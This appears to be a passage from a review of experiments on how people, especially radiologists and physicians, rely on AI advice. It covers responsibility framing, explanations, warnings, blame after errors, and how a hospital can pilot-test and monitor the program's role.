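Giving physicians full responsibility made almost no difference, although the confidence interval allows for a change of about 9 points either way. The drop with equal responsibility was not quite significant (p = 0.07). The 12.5-point gain with reminders was significant (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7) and would remain so after correcting for the comparison of three groups with the control.

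Physicians in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups, with no significant difference between the two. They also started with similar accuracy but finished 22 points apart, so the reminders seem to have changed which advice physicians accepted more than how much they accepted. That would be better discrimination, but Liu and Wu do not report acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, so nobody can calculate d′ from their results.

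Liu and Wu suggest that equal responsibility may have led physicians to leave some of the thinking to the AI. But simply deferring to GPT-5.2 would have lowered the physicians' accuracy only if it did worse than they did, and Liu and Wu don't report its accuracy on the ten cases. An older model, GPT-4, averaged 87% alone in the trial by Everett and colleagues. If GPT-5.2 did anywhere near as well, deferring to it would have raised the equal group's accuracy well above 50%.

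Liu and Wu also did not measure how responsible physicians felt. Their closest measure was how much credit physicians said they took for the diagnoses. The equal-responsibility and reminder groups both took less credit than the other groups, and reported less mental effort and better collaboration. One of these two groups was the least accurate and the other the most accurate, so sharing credit with an AI evidently does not determine how well people use it.

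If the gap between confidence and accuracy in the equal group reflects overconfidence, those physicians were about 88% confident on average but got half of the cases right, which would be alarming in a clinic. The small gap in the reminder group doesn't necessarily show that its members knew which of their diagnoses were wrong. A physician who was 72% confident about every case and right on 72% of them would have no gap on average, but their confidence wouldn't help them decide which cases to recheck.

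The reminders mentioned responsibility and also appeared at the moment of disagreement, so a neutral message at the same moment, such as "Please compare the two diagnoses again", might have worked just as well. To find out, researchers would need to vary the message and its timing separately. The gain is also surprisingly large for a reminder, given that seeing GPT-4's entire analysis raised the human-first physicians' scores by only 7 points in Everett and colleagues' trial. Because the reminders were tested with 24 physicians in each group and ten cases, their true effect could be much smaller, and alert fatigue could weaken reminders that appear at every disagreement. The reminders are cheap enough for a hospital to test, but it should not count on a 12-point gain.

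### Explanations and who seems responsible

An AI's explanations could change how responsible people feel for a decision, even if nobody mentions responsibility. Someone who can follow the AI's reasoning may begin to see the decision as the AI's. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with 200 people recruited online in March 2025. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with help from a statistical model. About half also saw how the car's features had affected the model's answer. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right only half the time.

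With such a poor adviser, people on average changed about one right answer to a wrong one and corrected only 0.6 wrong answers. Following the model therefore lowered their scores by an average of 0.4 out of 12.

Matschak and colleagues asked participants after the task to rate how transparent and competent the AI was and how responsible it was for the outcome. People who saw explanations rated the AI as more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also held it more responsible and trusted its competence more, and people who gave higher ratings on either measure more often abandoned right answers for the AI's wrong ones. Once the analysis accounted for responsibility and trust, people who found the AI more transparent abandoned fewer right answers, so transparency seemed to have a benefit that the other two effects cancelled out.

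Only the first link in this chain rests on random assignment. The others are correlations between measurements of the same people, so the cause could run the other way. A participant who had changed several answers to match the AI's might well say afterwards that the AI was responsible. The direct correlation between seeing explanations and holding the AI responsible was only 0.10, which could easily arise by chance among 200 people. The experiment is good evidence that people who hand over responsibility also follow more bad advice, but its evidence that explanations make them do so is too weak to justify a hospital withholding explanations.

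Matschak and colleagues propose reminding users that "Final decision authority remains with you", or asking them to justify any change to their first answer, but tested neither. The closest evidence on the reminder comes from Liu and Wu, whose full-responsibility group was about as accurate as the control group. Asking for a justification may be more promising because it requires people to do something.

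### Changing only the words

In all of these experiments except the accountability studies, the procedure changed along with the description. Cymek and colleagues' "team" saw marks, Liu and Wu's physicians received different prompts, and Matschak and colleagues added information to the screen. None of these experiments tested whether a label matters by itself, which would require giving everyone the same answers from the same AI in the same order and calling it an "advisor" for some people and a "decision-maker" or "teammate" for others. Lu and colleagues came closer by attributing the same kind of second opinion either to a person or to another AI, which made little difference to the trade-off they found.

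A label could affect reliance by implying something about the AI's quality. People might suppose that a hospital would call a program a decision-maker only if it had proved very accurate. If so, telling them the program's actual accuracy should remove most of the label's effect. Any remaining effect would be better evidence that the label had changed how responsible people felt.

Experiments on warnings give clearer evidence about the effect of what people are told. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, varied what people read before an otherwise identical task. Participants classified images of tissue as healthy or diseased according to which of two colours covered more of the image. A simulated AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images and was always wrong on the ten images of one type. Participants then classified 25 more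 images without the AI.

The table shows errors on the type of image that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | The same, but "80%" and "correct" | 20% | 13% |
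| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2: 198 people online | A general warning that AI can be biased and wrong | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: 243 people online | The general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The general warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The general warning nearly halved these errors in the second experiment but barely changed them in the third, although the wording was identical and the procedure nearly identical. Even with a warning, people in the third experiment made eight times as many errors as those who had never seen the AI's suggestions. Warnings therefore do not reliably prevent these errors when people can see the AI's wrong answer.

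Vicente and Matute argue that in the third experiment the warning still protected people from repeating the AI's errors after the AI was turned off. They note that the unwarned group did significantly worse than the group without AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this protection is uncertain.

They also conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy. Students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read "80% correct", but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Vicente and Matute describe an earlier experiment by Kim and Song in which either wording made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations than no information did, with no difference between the two wordings. Giving people an accurate figure probably matters more than how it is phrased.

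In the first experiment, the students who read nothing about accuracy made the most errors, yet they later gave the most accurate estimate of how often the AI had been wrong (22%, when the true figure was 17%). Like Skitka's students, they knew that the machine made mistakes and followed many of them anyway. People can know how often an AI is wrong without knowing which answers to doubt. Since all the errors here were on one type of image, a warning that named the type might have worked much better than a general one.

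The warnings did not make people noticeably worse on images the AI got right, but this task was a weak test of that. People made few errors without the AI, so they could ignore it and lose little accuracy. Radiologists would lose more accuracy by ignoring a program that is more accurate than they are.

### Blame after an error

People who judge an error afterwards know how the case turned out, which the radiologist did not. *Judging one's own or another person's responsibility in interaction* (2022) concludes that outside observers, such as managers, may overestimate how much a user contributed to an outcome and hold the user responsible for a bad result even when the user was right to trust the system.

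For example, suppose a program is right 95% of the time, a radiologist is right 75% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the program is right 86% of the time. A radiologist with no other reason to prefer one answer should follow the program, and will be wrong in the other 14% of disagreements. A manager who looks only at one of those errors sees a specialist who abandoned a correct reading because a computer disagreed.

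The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over the failure. She calls this operator a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot, which usually flew the plane, disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to take over.

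Approval roles can easily create a moral crumple zone. If a dangerous command that a tester approved in Anthropic's experiment had destroyed a customer's data, the records would have shown that a human authorised it. But when 86% of people in the same position make the same mistake, punishing one of them is unlikely to stop others from making it. Elish's argument does not excuse every operator. It would not excuse a radiologist who had the time, evidence and authority to correct the program but never opened the film.

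Expecting blame can also affect people's decisions. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. Radiologists who expect this have a reason to act on the AI's marks, even marks they believe are false. That would change their acceptance bias without changing how well they tell true marks from false ones. Tennis umpires' bias seems to have shifted in a similar way after Hawk-Eye began to expose their mistakes.

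Fear of blame can also lead people to overrule an AI too often. *Judging one's own or another person's responsibility in interaction* warns that users of a far more capable system may intervene more than necessary and worsen the overall result. A radiologist who expects criticism mainly for following the program has a reason to reject it, even where it is usually right. Whether fear of blame raises or lowers reliance depends on which mistake the hospital punishes more, so a radiologist told only to "take responsibility" would not know whether to accept more advice or less.

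A hospital can investigate a misread film without judging the error by its outcome alone. It can mix the film into the ordinary work of several other radiologists, giving them the same marks from the program and the same time to read it, without telling them what happened to the patient. If most of them make the same mistake, the hospital should change the arrangement. If nearly all of them read the film correctly, the hospital has better grounds for asking what went wrong with the original reading.

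## Choosing and testing a role for a given task

A hospital can learn a lot about an AI program's role before any patient depends on it by having radiologists read old films with known answers. It needs this test even if the program is accurate. Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026), in *2-Step Agent*, modelled a perfectly rational person who learns from a program's predictions, and found that a single wrong belief at the start could be enough to make this person's decisions worse with a sound program than without one. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, found in a toy simulation that suggesting the best action can also leave people worse off than no help. They recommend first estimating how often a person accepts suggestions and what they do after rejecting one.

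### Test the radiologist and the program alone

The hospital should start by having its radiologists and the program read the same films separately. The films should be recent ones from its own patients, with biopsies or follow-up scans to confirm the correct answers. Besides the accuracy of each, the hospital needs to know how often the radiologist and the program are both wrong on the same film. Here is an invented result for 400 films.

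| | Program right | Program wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Radiologist right** | 272 | 28 |
| **Radiologist wrong** | 68 | 32 |

As in the earlier worked case, the radiologist is right on 75% of these 400 films and the program on 85%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 15 films, but here both are wrong on 32. Choosing between their answers cannot correct those 32, so even perfect choices would give only 92% accuracy. If both are wrong on many films, the hospital may gain more from changing the program than from changing its role.

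The other two kinds of error cover the 68 films on which the program could correct the radiologist and the 28 on which it could mislead them. By the earlier break-even rule, a stricter design must therefore lower acceptance of wrong advice at least 2.4 times as much as acceptance of right advice. The hospital should make separate tables for films with and without cancer if it considers a missed cancer worse than a false alarm.

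### Estimate acceptance in a pilot

The hospital can then run a pilot in which radiologists judge each case before seeing the program's advice. It can measure how often radiologists who first disagree with the program then accept its advice, when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether adding reasons to the program's marks would cut acceptance of wrong advice from 20% to 10%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the improvement is real. The usual formula for the number of relevant cases per design is:

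n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two acceptance rates and p is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 to 80% power. With rates of 20% and 10%, n is about 200.

A case is relevant only if the radiologist was right at first and the program was wrong. If radiologists are right on 75% of the films that the program gets wrong, the hospital needs about 266 wrong-advice cases per design. A program that is right 85% of the time would make that many errors in about 1,770 ordinary films. In the table, radiologists and the program share some errors, so radiologists are right on only 28 of the program's 60 errors. At that rate, the hospital would need about 426 wrong-advice cases per design, which would take about 2,840 ordinary films.

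Selecting films that the program is known to misread could save time, but radiologists who saw it fail on every second film would soon stop trusting it, and their acceptance rates would no longer apply to ordinary work. The pilot also has to measure how much extra caution leads radiologists to reject correct advice. Detecting a fall in acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 25% takes about 400 cases in which only the program was right, or roughly 2,360 films with the overlap in the table.

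These numbers assume that every judgment comes from a different person. Twenty judgments by one radiologist provide less information than one judgment by each of twenty radiologists, because someone who accepts one wrong answer is more likely to accept the next. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of relevant judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. If each radiologist supplies 20 relevant judgments and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. The 200 cases become about 580, which takes 29 radiologists per design.

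A hospital with only ten radiologists per design can't solve this by adding films. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of films would provide no more information than 100 independent judgments. It would do better to have the same radiologists use both designs, in random order and on different films, which cancels out most of the differences between people. Reusing films creates a similar problem. If 20 radiologists each read the same ten films that the program misread, the hospital has 200 judgments but only ten examples of the program's mistakes.

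### Compare the roles on accuracy and cost

The hospital can use the counts and acceptance rates to estimate the results of each role. The table below uses the 400 films and the average rates from Berger and colleagues' datasets for people who receive advice and for tie-breakers in a confirmation tree.

| Arrangement | Right answers per 100 films | Human work per 100 films |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 75.0 | 100 readings |
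| Program as reviewer | 79.4 | 100 readings and 24 second looks |
| Confirmation tree | 83.4 | 124 readings |
| Program as decision-maker, with no one checking | 85.0 | None |

The last row has the fewest errors and the least work, but the hospital must also consider which errors remain and whether the law allows the arrangement. If two roles have similar results, the hospital should repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest acceptance rates consistent with the pilot data. If the ranking changes, the pilot was too small to show which role is better.

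### Predict designs that nobody has tried

In other designs, the AI could decide some films and leave the rest to people, and it could show them an exact probability, a rough rating or nothing. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) introduces a way to predict the accuracy of all these designs from one experiment in which people see the AI's probability on every case.

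Their method starts with *calibrated* probabilities, which means that 70% of the statements rated 70% likely to be true are true. The researchers then estimate a curve, V(x), which gives the share of cases that people get right after seeing the probability x. They call this curve a *sufficient statistic* because, under their main assumption, it includes everything a designer needs to know about how people behave, including the effects of their biases and any loss of effort.

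The designer compares V(x) with the accuracy of following the AI, which is the larger of x and 1 − x. If the AI gives a 90% probability and people who see that figure are right 84% of the time, following the AI would be more accurate, so the AI should decide those cases. If the AI gives 50% and people are right 62% of the time, a person should decide.

Designers can also use the curve to decide how much to tell people about the AI's confidence. If a display replaces a range of probabilities with their average, people's expected accuracy is the curve's value at that average. Where the curve bends upwards, showing exact probabilities gives better results than showing averages. The curve could bend downwards if people stopped trying whenever the AI seemed confident, and hiding some information would then help.

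All this assumes that people respond only to the probability they see, not to how it is worded or to the mix of cases behind it. A rating of 50% must have the same effect whether the AI's estimate is 50% for every case in the group, or 0% for half the cases and 100% for the other half, averaged into one rating.

To test the method, Agarwal and colleagues asked people in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. They did worse than the AI when this estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and better when it was in between. In the second stage, about 2,000 other people tried five designs, judging eight statements under each.

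| Design | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
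| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The design in the first row did best by this method. It was more accurate than showing people the probability on every case (by 2.6 percentage points), the AI alone (by 1.6 points) and people alone (by 6 points). But almost all the gain came from dividing the cases. Showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

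Dividing the cases also saved time. People spent an average of 45 seconds per statement when they decided everything with the AI's probability. Human time fell to an average of 20 seconds per statement with the first design and 16 with the second, counting the statements the AI decided. A hospital with similar results might choose the second design, which also rules out over-reliance on the AI for the films that people decide.

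Each prediction was within 1.6 points of the result, although a joint test suggests that the differences were not all due to chance (p = 0.01). People without AI did better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for them. This overlap could be larger in radiology, where the person and the program both work from the same film, and that could make the predictions less accurate.

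The method also does not cover human-first designs, because it uses data from people who saw the AI's probability before judging. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this matters little in their task, because a statistical rule combining participants' answers with the AI's probabilities reached 75.3%, hardly better than their favoured design. However, those participants had already seen the AI's probability, so independent first answers might have added more. A hospital considering both orders should split its pilot, with some films read human-first to measure acceptance and others AI-first to estimate the curve.

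The experiment also shows why a hospital should find out the reason for under-reliance before correcting it. The fact-checkers gave the AI's information roughly the right weight but were far too sure of their own. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. In the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's evidence too little weight but were not overconfident in their own. Telling the radiologists how accurate the program is could help them, but the fact-checkers first needed to learn how often they themselves were wrong.

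### Choose the kind of help case by case

Even when people make every final decision, the AI does not have to advise them every time. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) examines an earlier experiment in which people estimated whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. In 66% of the predictions, the person's first estimate was at least as accurate as the algorithm's. When the person's first estimate was more accurate, seeing the algorithm's estimate made their final one worse 32% of the time.

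They therefore trained a second model to predict, from the case and the person's first estimate, whether the algorithm would do better than the person. People saw the algorithm's estimate only when the second model predicted that it would. In a new experiment with 1,096 crowd workers, the system gave advice on 37% of predictions, and it was correct about whether to give advice 74% of the time.

| When people saw advice | Average score | Advice accepted |
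|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | – |
| After every first estimate | 0.578 | 31% |
| At random times | 0.578 | 68% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.622 | 74% |

The score is 1 minus the difference between the estimated risk and the outcome, so someone who estimates a 30% risk for a defendant who then keeps to the terms scores 0.7. The algorithm alone scored about 0.60. On a second score, which penalises large errors more heavily, selective advice still did better than constant advice, but the algorithm alone did best.

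Acceptance more than doubled even when the advice came at random, so people may pay more attention to advice when it is rare. But people who received advice at random scored no higher than those who always received it. People benefited from good timing as well as from fewer interruptions.

The selective system also changed which errors people made. With it, they wrongly classed 23% of those who kept to the terms as likely violators, compared with 38% under constant advice, but they missed 51% of actual violators, compared with 42%. A court would have to decide whether that trade-off was acceptable, and a hospital whose priority is to avoid missing cancers might reject a similar one.

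Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, add the cost of the expert's time. Their advisor contradicts an expert only when the expected improvement is worth the interruption. For a yes/no question where all errors cost the same, their loss formula implies that the advisor should contradict the expert if

chance of acceptance × (chance the AI is right − chance the expert is right) × cost of an error > cost of resolving the disagreement

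In the 400-film example, the program is right in 71% of disagreements and the radiologist in 29%. Radiologists accept about 30% of the advice. The formula's first two terms multiply to 0.125, so an objection is worthwhile only if an error is more than eight times as bad as a second look. The formula assumes that people accept right and wrong advice equally often when the confidence on both sides is the same, so it undervalues advice to people who can tell right advice from wrong. If radiologists accept 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, an error would need to be only about 5.5 times as bad as a second look.

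Wolczynski and colleagues tested the selective advisor on simulated experts making decisions about heart disease, loans and staff turnover. An advisor trained only to be accurate and to comment on every case could do more harm than good, even when it was more accurate than the expert. The selective advisor generally helped or at least avoided harm. One simulated doctor was right for 90% of men and 60% of women but was equally confident about both. With this doctor, the selective advisor gave 65% of its advice on women, although most patients were men, and learned to give advice confident enough for the doctor to accept.

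These results show that the method can work when experts behave as the researchers assumed, but real doctors may not. The method also rewards advice for being persuasive, so a hospital that used it would need to monitor closely how often doctors accept wrong advice. The results also depend on how heavily each type of error is weighted. When a missed case of heart disease was weighted three times as heavily as a false alarm, the advisor corrected 70% of the simulated doctor's misses but raised total errors by about 18%.

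A system can also vary the kind of help it gives. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 142 people chose exercise prescriptions for fictitious patients. The help they received varied randomly and included a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone and help on request. A program then used *reinforcement learning* to learn from records of their choices which kind of help worked best, given the AI's certainty, the person's knowledge and how much the person enjoyed thinking hard. Because the program learned from existing records, the researchers could inspect its choices before anyone used it.

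In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, the program chose what help to give each person. When it chose help to maximise accuracy, people were more accurate than those with any other kind of support. Harvard's engineering school reports that they often did better than both people alone and the AI alone. The program was less successful at teaching people the task. When it chose help to maximise learning, people learned more than with the accuracy version only in the first experiment, and only if they did not enjoy thinking hard. Those people also rarely asked for help when it was optional, so a hospital that offers advice only on request may not reach them.

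Adaptive help makes a system harder to test, because the pilot study has to cover every kind of help for every kind of user. A hospital with a few dozen radiologists could probably test a simple rule, such as hiding the program's answer when its confidence is low, but not a separate policy for each radiologist.

### Test with known wrong answers

Before launch, the radiologists should try the chosen design on films the program is known to misread. The errors should be the program's own, since randomly reversed answers may be easier to spot. The set should include both tumours the program missed and false marks, mixed with enough correctly read films to keep the program's accuracy realistic.

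The hospital should decide beforehand how many errors radiologists must catch, because almost any result can seem acceptable afterwards. It also needs enough test films to estimate the catch rate precisely. If radiologists catch 30 of 40 errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is about 60% to 86%, even if their judgments are independent. If the catch rate is too low, the hospital can change the display or the role and test again with new films, since the radiologists may remember the old ones.

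### Watch for changes after launch

A role that passes these tests can still fail later, when people get used to the program or the patients change. Each of the usual warning signs can also have a harmless explanation.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | Worrying explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides fall close to zero | The program has become more accurate | People approve its answers without looking | Insert films with known errors |
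| Decision times fall | People have had practice, or the cases are easier | People search less of the film | Compare accuracy and time on similar films |
| First answers stop varying | People have learned from the program | People enter "normal" as a formality or guess the program's answer | Compare first answers with biopsies and follow-up scans |
| Disagreements rise suddenly | New staff read differently | A new scanner has made the program less accurate | Have specialists reread a sample of disputed films |

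The pilot gives a baseline for later override rates. In the 400-film example, radiologists would reject the program's objections on about 17 of every 100 films. If that fell to 1 in 100, either the program or the radiologists must have changed a great deal.

Faster decisions are hard to interpret even in a controlled experiment. In the first stage of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was completely uncertain. They also became faster after about 25 statements, possibly with a gain in accuracy. A hospital should therefore compare times only between films for which the program reported about the same confidence.

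People's first answers can also come to resemble the algorithm's without becoming much better. Noti and Chen measured how much the spread of people's first estimates differed from the algorithm's, with zero meaning identical. The difference was 0.92 for people who never saw advice, 0.47 for those with selective advice and 0.32 for those with constant advice. Close imitation was evidently not the best way to learn, since people with selective advice gave the best first estimates. Theirs were at least as accurate as the algorithm's 62% of the time, compared with 58% for people with constant advice.

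Inserting known errors gives the clearest warning, but it takes time. To detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60% with 80% power, a hospital would need about 80 test readings before the change and 80 after it. At ten readings a week, each set would take eight weeks. Running the program every week on the same stored films would reveal the effect of a software update sooner, but not the effect of a new scanner or of radiologists who have stopped looking.
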